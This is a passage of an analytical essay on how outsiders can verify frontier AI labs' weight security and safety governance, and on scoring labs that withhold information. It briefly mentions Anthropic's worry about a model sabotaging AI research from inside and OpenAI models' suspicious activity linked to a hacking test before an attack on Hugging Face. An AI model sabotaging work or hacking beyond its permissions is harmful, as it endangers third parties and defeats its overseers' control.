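The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that some developers have promised to protect their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security. A promise shows what a lab is aiming for, but it can be too vague for outsiders to tell whether the lab has kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers, and eventually for states, once its models showed certain dangerous abilities. The assessment gave the company's framework zero for quantitative security thresholds.

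Anthropic has published much more. In May 2025 it said it had put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections into force, and it described them in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had added more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires.

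The report also explains the limits on outgoing data that Karnofsky worried had taken too much of the security team's attention. Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave makes them slow to steal. A thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours to steal a one-terabyte model. At one megabyte a second, the theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the lab time to notice. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become strict enough only over time. It also credited them with improving the rest of its security, since they forced staff to work out how data left the company's systems, which helped them detect attacks.

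Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and another senior official made the final decision on whether the company met the standard. The declaration therefore shows that senior people vouched for the company's security, but not that anyone independent confirmed it. It does contain specific claims, such as the second official's approval, that an employee or a later investigator could contradict.

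A list of controls doesn't show how consistently a lab applies them. Anthropic admitted that it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, but it didn't say how many there were.

Staff numbers are similarly hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute could not assess what labs spend on protecting weights. The closest figure Anthropic published was the share of its employees in "security and security-adjacent roles", which was 5.2 percent. Under its policy, Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 percent. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2 percent would be 52 employees, and no longer counting three of them as security staff would put the company below that range.

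Certificates are stronger evidence in one way, because they involve an outside auditor. Anthropic lists four, including SOC 2 Type 2, which covers whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and ISO 27001, which covers how it manages information security. The auditor checks a defined set of controls and procedures, so a certificate doesn't show that a skilled attacker would fail. Anthropic's policy mentions SOC 2 compliance as outside validation under ASL-2, its lower standard, which is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. Certificates can help identify a lab that neglects the basics, but they are much less useful for comparing labs that all have them.

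A bug bounty shows that a lab will pay outsiders to find flaws, and RAND expects one from SL2 upwards. The bounty that Anthropic's report describes in most detail pays for jailbreaks, though the company also invites testers to look for weaknesses that could expose the weights. It therefore matters which flaws a bounty covers. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, since a low number may mean there are few flaws or few people looking.

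### Anthropic's change to its insider rules

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it declared ASL-3 in force, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes every insider who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. It still covers other insiders. Anthropic could therefore meet the new standard without protecting the weights against the employees best placed to steal them.

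Anthropic calls this "a minor revision" in its change log and gives two reasons for it in the policy. First, ASL-3 is partly meant to stop large numbers of people from using a model to help make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic argues that these people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees capable of theft add little to the risk. Second, the standard also applies to models that can automate AI research, where Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging its work from inside.

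The first reason is plausible for a single theft by someone who keeps the weights private. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute it at scale, so one dishonest employee might supply many people. RAND adds that protections against insiders also work against outsiders who take over an employee's account or device. ASL-3 still covers criminal hackers, and this is a natural way for them to get in. Requiring a second person's approval should help against both insiders and hackers.

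The change also makes it easy to confuse ASL-3 with RAND's SL3. Both cover organised cybercrime, but SL3 covers insiders more fully, so Anthropic could have met ASL-3 in May 2025 even if no company met SL3 two months later.

The timing suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to meet the standard as earlier worded. But it may instead have decided that the extra protection wasn't worthwhile, or wanted to settle an unclear point before the standard took effect. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic promised more work on "more sophisticated insider threats". The company deserves credit for publishing the change and its reasons, since outsiders could not otherwise have discussed it. They still couldn't find out how many employees the exclusion covered or whether the company's security had met the old standard.

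A later dispute showed how unclear the new wording was. Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that the cloud companies hosting Anthropic's models could steal the weights if their executives wanted to. Jason Clinton, a senior Anthropic security official, replied that the ASL-3 protections covered cloud providers too, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Karnofsky replied that the scenario was outside the policy because it involved insiders.

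Habryka estimated that this reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people "sophisticated insiders", whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with such access. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead. Habryka thought it unlikely that a cloud company would attempt such a theft within a year, so the immediate danger may have been small. But if a senior person at Anthropic couldn't explain the wording, outsiders had little chance of judging whether the company complied with it.

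### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology and stole details of how its AI systems were designed. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) relays the New York Times' finding that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but the public found out from the Times in July 2024.

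OpenAI's executives reportedly kept quiet about the breach of the company's internal messaging system because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. According to Verdict, they also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that the company didn't tell the FBI either.

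If a theft exposes no customer data, it is reasonable to conclude that customers don't need a warning, but the theft may still matter to everyone else. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that knowledge of how to build better AI is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. Stealing this knowledge can sometimes make dangerous capabilities easier to build. OpenAI's weights may have been well protected throughout, even though a lone hacker could enter a forum where people discussed valuable ideas.

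For those 15 months, anyone judging OpenAI by its public record would have missed the intrusion. This is the missing-evidence effect, and these reports contain no sign that OpenAI had moved effort away from security to look better in public. Keeping the method of attack secret could have been justified at first, but the company could have disclosed that an intrusion had happened once it had closed the way in.

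OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack much faster, though Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, still reported calls for "more transparency". The company may have become more open since 2023, but it also had much less to gain by saying nothing once the victim had gone public.

### Evidence that would not help attackers

Labs could publish the results of outside penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, without revealing the methods used. Readers would need to know who did the testing, how long they had, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights. At SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team that has substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and that also tests for insider threats. Failure by such a team is good evidence of security, unlike failure by two people who spent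 a week looking at the company's website. If the testers succeed, the lab can fix the flaw before publishing the result.

RAND also expects labs at SL4 and above to test their security by trying to steal their own weights. A lab could report how many of these attempts its security staff detected, and how quickly. That would show whether its monitoring works without describing the monitoring systems.

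An independent assessor could also confirm which security level a lab has reached. The statement would need a date and a list of the systems it covers, including those of cloud providers, because someone might steal the weights from a copy on an overlooked machine. The assessor wouldn't have to reveal how any defence works. Publishing a low level might encourage criminals to attack, so a lab that fell short might reasonably ask for a few months to improve before the assessor published the result. Without a deadline, though, the lab could use the delay to hide bad security.

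It is useful to know how long a lab takes to fix known flaws, because attackers often rely on old ones. RAND describes criminals who extorted money between 2015 and 2018 using flaws identified from 2010 to 2012. A breach at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. Anthropic's ASL-3 report lists treating risks faster as a goal but gives no times.

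A lab could publish how long it takes to fix security flaws, grouped by severity, a few months late and without naming the flaws. An average or median alone could mislead. If a lab fixes nine serious flaws in two days each but takes 200 days to fix the tenth, its median is two days, but an attacker needs only the tenth flaw. The lab should therefore also publish its longest delay and the number of flaws still open. An outside auditor would have to check how the lab rates severity, because the lab could otherwise improve its figures by rating serious flaws as minor.

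Better hardware may eventually make some of this easier to verify. *AI Security Priorities* discusses purpose-built devices that would store the weights and physically protect them, which could help other parties check a lab's commitments about who can use a model and where. Until labs have such devices, outsiders will depend on people who have seen the systems.

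## How boards and executives make safety decisions

Nobody can test a lab's board the way a hired expert can test its security, by trying to break in. Outsiders can look up who appoints the directors and who has the authority to stop a release. They seldom learn what managers told the directors, what the directors asked, or whether the directors ever rejected a proposal.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most…*, reports that in autumn 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models,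 and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony.

The committee has used its power to delay models, but the public still doesn't know which ones, for how long or why. Kolter's answer also weakens the argument for keeping such information confidential, since OpenAI's competitors learned nothing useful from the number of delays.

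### OpenAI's safety committee and advisory group

OpenAI does its commercial work through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this arrangement in October 2025 on several conditions. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and ignore shareholders' financial interests. Kolter's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can require safeguards or halt a release.

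According to a November update from Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general count everything the committee's members do and decide as a safety and security issue. The committee can therefore bring a subject under the rule by acting on it, but it must first know about the subject, and it depends heavily on the people it oversees for that information. OpenAI says its leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases.

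*OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, finds that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The review also notes that Adam D'Angelo, one of the safety committee's original members, has a personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Such ties don't show that anyone put money before safety, but they make it more important to know how the directors voted.

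OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company reviews a model's safety before release. Staff first run automated tests for dangerous capabilities and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior safety staff. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed one, staff write another report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

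The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end the leadership's power to override the group. One argument for keeping that power is that somebody has to answer for the decision. Another is that staff may object more freely when their objection doesn't stop a launch by itself. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how often leaders overrule the group, and even a count of zero could mean either that leaders always follow the advice or that the group never gives advice they would reject.

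On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by the company's models to a hacking test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee knew about this or about the earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has any staff of its own. The committee might be borrowing capable people from the company without announcing it, but they would be helping to oversee their own employer.

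To judge whether this safeguard works, an outsider would need to know:

- what the committee's contract with the company lets it approve or refuse, since OpenAI hasn't published the contract
- what managers told the committee before each major release, and when they told it about the problems that led to the Hugging Face attack
- which two releases the committee delayed, and what changed before they went ahead
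- how often leaders have overruled the Safety Advisory Group, and whether the committee heard about it each time
- how many people work for the committee, and who can dismiss them

Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that people should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee has earned some credit for the two delays but little for anything else, because outsiders can see hardly any of its work.

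### The 2023 crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI's earlier board had the more drastic power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it did. Sam Altman returned five days later after employees protested. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. Throughout that year, outsiders could learn from OpenAI's public description of itself that a nonprofit board was in control, but not that one of its members doubted the chief executive.

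Directors later said they had lacked basic information. Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. According to a news report carried by Sarkariforms, another former director, Tasha McCauley, said in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model and had wrongly cited the company's legal department.

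These witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and some of the testimony comes from a case that OpenAI describes as an attempt to damage a competitor. By the company's account, a law firm it hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety were not the reason. But a board can't supervise safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive says, whatever the original dispute was about. If Toner is right, the directors had the authority to intervene but didn't know enough to use it well.

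The crisis also showed that staff can limit a board's power in a way no charter mentions. The directors were legally entitled to dismiss Altman, but a company can't operate if its staff leave. Rosie Campbell, a witness at the trial, recalled believing that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart. A committee that wanted to block an important release today might face similar pressure, and outsiders can't tell from the public rules how its members would respond.

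### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors for Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five people with no financial stake in the company, who select and can remove a share of the board that grows over time to a majority. The lawyers who helped design the Trust write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it brings together experts in AI and ethics. Anthropic says the Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, a drug company executive, joined the board.

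The trustees own no shares and get none of the profits, as Anthropic noted when the economist Ben Bernanke joined them. They do receive a fee, which the reporter Cory Weinberg put at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year shortly before the company filed to go public. He also cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety. A trustee who wants to keep the fee has some reason to avoid a fight with the company, though much less than a large shareholder would.

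Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) describes a securities filing from the same month that sets out how the Trust shares power with Anthropic's seven founders. The Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the founders hold through a joint company carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders lose this control if the joint company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended. A securities filing is good evidence for rules like these because a company can be liable for false statements in it.

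The Trust's influence depends a great deal on who can amend its powers. Under the original 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent. Founders with 50.1 percent of the votes would win any vote that needs a simple majority. If an amendment needed 75 percent, a hypothetical figure, they would also have to win about half of the remaining votes. Other shareholders could then block the change, but they might well want a weaker Trust themselves.

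The Trust is also a slower safeguard than a committee that can halt a release. Trustees who think a model is dangerous can advise the board or replace directors, but choosing new directors takes time. A board majority chosen by the Trust could in principle dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, who is a founder, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Outsiders can't know whether the Trust's appointees would do so.

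The facts that would help are different from those at OpenAI:

- which safety results the trustees see, and whether they see them before a release or afterwards
- whether the Trust has ever removed a director, refused to reappoint one, or chosen somebody the founders opposed
- whether directors chosen by the Trust have voted against management on a question of safety
- whether anyone has proposed amending the Trust's powers, and who objected
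- what the trustees said about the company's decision to weaken its scaling policy

Outsiders can see for themselves that two of the original trustees, including Christiano, left in December 2023 and April 2024, and that the Trust was slow to replace them. The delay is a reason to ask how active the Trust was at the time, though the trustees may simply have been looking for the right people.

### The weakened pause commitments

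In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Its reviewers complained of shifting standards and said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The companies' main reason is that a lab that stops alone falls behind its rivals. Google DeepMind argued in its 2025 framework that one company's security measures lose much of their value unless the rest of the field adopts them too. The institute says some of the four companies now make their pledges depend on what competitors do.

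OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually specific about what should happen if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would then already be more dangerous, so its own safeguards could prevent less of the harm. It may lower them, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information showing that it is more protective.

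Weakening safeguards because a rival has weaker ones is reasonable for one company considering one rival. If criminals can already get dangerous help from an unguarded model, a second model with weaker safeguards may add little risk. But when several companies reason this way, each may find that its own contribution is small. If each only has to stay a little safer than the worst competitor, the least careful company influences everyone's standards. OpenAI's conditions limit this danger without removing it. Outsiders could check whether the company had announced a change, but they would have to trust its judgement that the overall risk had hardly risen.

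The companies could reply that they still support pausing together. Anthropic and OpenAI say the industry should be able to slow down or stop, and the head of Google DeepMind says he would back a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers would take effect only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Nobody has offered to go first or defined what would trigger the pause. People who think a lone pause is useless will find the offers consistent with the weaker pledges, while those who think a leading lab could bring others along will see a promise that may never apply.

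A weakened commitment can also be hard to recognise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain objects that it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches the most dangerous level (Critical). The new framework also applies mainly to models released outside the company. OpenAI says that the new framework covers the legal baseline and that the older one remains in force. The two accounts are compatible, but California's penalties apply to breaches of the new framework, so the commitment to stop development has weaker legal backing.

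A company can do both less and more than its safety framework says. OpenAI's older framework said the company expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in hacking, but it had not yet updated the framework. It did pause some training and testing, and it promised new safeguards. An outsider would have had to check both the document and the company's conduct to see that OpenAI had paused some work but was still working out its safeguards at the last minute.

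Outsiders can compare the old and new versions of a pledge, but they can't tell from the text why the company changed it. Its leaders may have studied the problem for a year and concluded that pausing would do no good unless other companies paused too, or a promising model may have been about to cross a threshold and the old wording had become inconvenient. The new wording could be the same in either case. To tell which happened, outsiders would want to know when somebody first proposed the change, what the latest test results were at that point, who objected, and which alternatives the board considered.

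OpenAI now commits to explaining material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework in a public changelog within 30 days and to presenting them to the safety committee. The changelog is useful, but it gives the company's final reasons and need not record any disagreement. At Google DeepMind, even the formal structure is incomplete. The institute's reviewers could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

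### Records that would reveal decisions

A lab could show much more about how it makes safety decisions without revealing how its models work. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine these decisions as well as the models. To protect secrets, they suggest that part of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board would receive the full findings, and the public would receive a summary.

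The most useful record would probably be a log that lists each safety objection, its date, who dealt with it and the outcome. Suppose a lab logs 12 objections in a year. Eight lead to changes before release, staff withdraw one, and executives overrule three. The lab could publish those numbers without naming a model, and an assessor could read the three overruled objections in full. At OpenAI, such a log should have included the twelve employees' reported recommendation to tell the police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker. An empty log would be as ambiguous as an absence of whistleblowing complaints, so the assessor would also need to interview staff.

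Dissenting votes are easy to count, but they understate disagreement because directors often settle their differences before a vote. For example, the two formal requests for delay in Kolter's testimony don't include the many times a question from the committee held up a model. Assessors should also ask which proposals managers withdrew or changed after directors raised doubts.

Dates can show whether a safety review had any chance of affecting the decision. If executives approved a model's launch on 1 June and the report on its safeguards arrived on 3 June, the report can't have informed the approval. If the board was briefed the evening before the launch, the directors had a right to object but hardly any time to do so. A lab can show an assessor these dates while revealing almost nothing about the model.

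Some of these records should exist already. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it will document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. Under the newer framework, OpenAI also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement. Six months later, an assessor could check whether any of those changes had happened and ask whether anyone had reconsidered the decision.

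### Whether inspection would make directors write less

Directors who expect an assessor to read their minutes may keep them short, or settle difficult questions by telephone. This would fit Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that avoid close inspection because it would create a record of their own inconsistency. If directors do this, asking for records could keep the evidence assessors want from being written down. It could perhaps also make decisions worse, since people who write nothing down forget why they decided.

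The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence of how publishing discussions changes them. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that verbatim transcripts of their meetings existed, and the Fed began to publish them after a delay of five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement in the discussion. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) found that less experienced members also conformed more, but came to meetings better prepared.

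The Fed's members knew that the public would eventually read their words. An assessor bound to secrecy should inhibit directors less, especially if the assessor publishes only dates, counts and a general judgement. Directors at AI labs already have reason to be careful, because a court can order a company to hand over its documents, as has happened to OpenAI. Inspection would add to that caution.

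The argument that records inhibit discussion applies most to transcripts and detailed minutes, which capture half-formed thoughts that may embarrass people later. It applies less to a few lines recording what the board decided, when, based on which reports and over whose objections. Directors could still leave out an awkward objection, but the employee who raised it will often have an email about it, and an assessor who can interview staff has a fair chance of finding out.

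## How to score a lab on conduct it does not show

Most evaluators can't interview a lab's staff or read its board papers, so they have to decide how to score a lab when it leaves a question unanswered. Their choice affects how accurate the score is and how much the lab will want to tell them next time.

Gaps in disclosure matter because developers don't leave them at random. Cambridge University's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents in which 198 of 1,350 entries had no public information. These gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with the systems around them. An evaluator who averages only the available information will therefore learn least about some of the most important topics.

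### When silence is bad news

Buyers should often treat a seller's silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by promising seven. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty. A seller with anything in the box therefore does best to state the true number.

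Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any fact about a product but can't misreport one. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. This approach appeals to people who judge AI labs because it requires no access to them. If everyone assumed the worst about whatever a lab didn't disclose, a lab that monitored most of its internal use would say so, and then a lab that monitored half would have to say so too, to avoid looking like one that monitored nothing.

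But the argument depends on conditions that labs only partly meet. One is that disclosure has almost no drawbacks. Grossman notes that a doctor could truthfully explain his contribution to the study of ulcers, but the patient might need four years of medical school to understand him. A lab that describes its defences may also help an attacker. When the drawbacks outweigh the gain in reputation, good labs stay silent too.

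The seller must also know the facts, and a lab may not have measured them. Suppose the share of internal use that labs monitor is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, but half of the labs have never measured it and can't prove that they haven't. A lab that measured a low share can then keep quiet and pass for one that has no figure. Readers who reason correctly will expect a silent lab to monitor about 41 percent, because that is the average across the labs with no figure and those that measured less than 41 percent. Only labs that measured more than that will publish. Silence should still lower readers' estimate, since the average lab monitors 50 percent, but it doesn't show that a lab monitors nothing. For some conditions, though, not knowing is itself a failing. A lab that has no idea how much of its internal use it monitors is not supervising that use well.

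In Milgrom's model, buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something. But a lab's silence about how many exceptions it makes to its security rules means little if nobody has ever asked. Evaluators can easily fix this by publishing their questions and recording which ones each lab declined to answer.

Outsiders also can't check what a lab says about itself as easily as a buyer can count apples. Grossman suggests that when quality is hard to verify, sellers can offer a warranty against something buyers will notice, such as a car breaking down. A lab could promise to compensate anyone its models harm during internal tests, which would be costly for a careless lab. This would work better for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face than for stolen model weights, because people outside the lab might never notice the theft.

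Finally, readers may be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had private information and could reveal it to or withhold it from a second player, who then had to act. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Those who withheld more tended to expect a trusting response, and on average they were right. Many of the players who received no information were not suspicious enough, unless they repeatedly learned how their earlier decisions had turned out. People who judge AI labs seldom get that feedback and may wait years to learn what a lab left out, so an evaluator can't rely on them to allow for missing information and has to account for it in the score.

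### Three ways to score the same two labs

To illustrate the effect of the scoring rule, suppose an evaluator marks two labs from 0 to 1 on ten equally weighted conditions. Lab A scores 0.9 on each of six conditions and reveals nothing about the other four. Lab B reveals its conduct on all ten, scoring 0.7 on each of the same six and 0.6 on each of the other four.

| Scoring rule | Lab A | Lab B | Result |
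|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the six conditions that both labs show | 0.90 | 0.70 | A leads |
| Give zero for each gap | 0.54 | 0.66 | B leads |
| Give the lowest and highest possible score | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0.66 | No ranking |

Scoring Lab A on only its six visible conditions is equivalent to assuming that its four hidden ones also average 0.9. Giving the hidden conditions zero is a form of worst-case imputation, which fills a gap with the worst plausible value. Reporting the range of possible scores requires no assumption about the hidden conditions, and it can still focus the argument. Lab A is the better lab if its hidden conditions average more than 0.3, so anyone who prefers it has to explain why they expect an average above that.

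These rules also give Lab A different incentives to publish its results or withhold them. If its hidden conditions average 0.6, like Lab B's, its true score is 0.78. Once Lab A published them, an evaluator who averages whatever a lab shows would lower its score from 0.90 to 0.78, while one who gives zero for gaps would raise it from 0.54 to 0.78.

A range is the most accurate summary, but readers who want a ranking may just take the midpoint. Lab A's midpoint is 0.74, which puts it ahead of Lab B. Using the midpoint amounts to giving each gap a score of 0.5, so a lab whose hidden conduct deserves less than that would prefer to keep it hidden. An evaluator could publish the whole range but base any endorsement on the lower end.

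The worst plausible value can be above zero. If Lab A has a security certificate that rules out complete neglect, an evaluator might give it 0.2 for each of the four gaps. Its score would then be 0.62, still below Lab B's.

Worst-case imputation mainly addresses the missing-evidence effect. It makes a lab more willing to disclose evidence, but gives it no reason to work harder on things it can never show. If Lab A has no safe way to demonstrate how well it protects its weights, it gets zero whether its security is good or bad. To reduce the effort-shifting effect, an evaluator has to give the lab some way to earn credit for good security.

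### High substitute values in the Acid Rain Program

American air pollution rules have treated missing readings both leniently and harshly. In an interview with Resources, a publication of the research institute Resources for the Future, Eric Zou describes newer work with two colleagues on air quality monitors that are supposed to run every day. At many sites, the monitors seemed more likely to stop working when local governments expected bad air and issued pollution warnings. The area around one monitor, on a firehouse roof in Jersey City, issued about 21 warnings over the years they studied, and the monitor was most likely to have no data on those days.

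Zou thinks American air is too clean for pollution to have broken the equipment, and he blames the incentives instead. Regulators leave out missing days when they calculate a county's average, which has the same effect as assuming those days were average. A county can therefore improve its record by failing to report readings on its worst days.

The Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power stations, handles gaps very differently. Each plant measures what comes out of its chimneys continuously, and when a reading is missing, the operator has to fill it in according to eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. The substitute gets higher as gaps become longer or more frequent. For sulphur dioxide, the operator uses these values:

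| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | A value higher than 90 percent of recent readings, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 90 to 95 percent | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | A value higher than 95 percent of recent readings, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
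| 80 to 90 percent | The highest recent reading | The highest recent reading |
| Below 80 percent | The plant's maximum potential concentration | The plant's maximum potential concentration |

Recent readings are those from the last 720 valid hours, or about a month of operation. A high substitute value hurts the operator because regulators use the figures to decide whether the plant has stayed within its emissions allowances.

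The EPA (2021) analyzed about 181 million hourly values for sulphur dioxide and other measurements from 3,963 generating units between 2015 and 2019. Plants had measured 99.4 percent of these values and substituted only 0.6 percent. The substitution rate was highest for the flow of gas up the chimney, at 1.1 percent of hours.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the high substitutes caused the good reporting. The law requires plants to monitor continuously, and the EPA's figures include no comparison group of plants that could leave gaps without penalty. The firehouse monitor isn't a close comparison either, since it measured the air over a whole neighbourhood and the polluters didn't run it.

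The rule would also need changes before anyone could apply it to AI labs. It is lenient towards short gaps because a power station can't hide much in one missing hour. But a lab that answers 34 out of 35 questions could have terrible security and have skipped the one question that would reveal it. An evaluator might be lenient about a missing benchmark result, but shouldn't be about a missing answer on who can copy the weights. A plant can also pick a high value from a month of past readings, whereas an evaluator has to estimate how bad a lab's hidden conduct could plausibly be. Zou suggests filling gaps in air quality data with readings from nearby monitors, but labs that disclose something are probably better at it than labs that don't, so using their average would overrate a lab that stays silent.

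### How a pass loses value

Conditions that a lab visibly meets can also become less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts. In a hypothetical group of 200 labs, half are adequate, and 90 percent of the adequate labs and 30 percent of the inadequate ones pass a test. Of the 120 labs that pass, 90 are adequate, so a lab that passes has a 75 percent chance of being adequate. If the inadequate labs then learn how to pass and 80 percent of them do, 170 labs pass and still only 90 are adequate. The chance falls to 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent for a lab that hasn't been tested.

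The evaluator would see the pass rate rise from 60 to 85 percent, but that could mean labs had improved. If the test still worked as well as at first, an 85 percent pass rate would mean that about 92 percent of labs were now adequate. To tell whether labs have improved or only learned the test, an evaluator needs other evidence. For instance, when an accident or a leak reveals how a lab behaved, the evaluator can check whether that lab had passed. With only about a dozen frontier labs, any estimate of how many inadequate ones pass will be rough. But an evaluator can trust a condition more in its first year, before labs have had time to prepare, than in its fifth.

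An old test may still be good at catching failures. If 99 percent of adequate labs and 80 percent of inadequate ones pass, a pass raises confidence that a lab is adequate from 50 percent to only 55, but a fail lowers it to 5. Publishing a safety framework may now be such a test. Having one is weak evidence that a lab is adequate, but lacking one after years of public pressure is fairly strong evidence that it isn't.

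### Questions that labs can't predict

Evaluators can slow this loss of value by changing what they ask. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. The paper also describes how American law schools game the US News rankings, which use published weights. Some schools have cut their full-time student numbers to raise the median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve the employment figures.

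Their model resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's, except that only the worker knows which of two tasks is easier. If the worker knows the pay formula, they concentrate too much on the easier task. So the employer announces two formulas, each paying more for a different task, and will choose between them at random. A worker who dislikes risk then does a fair amount of both, to avoid neglecting the task that turns out to pay more.

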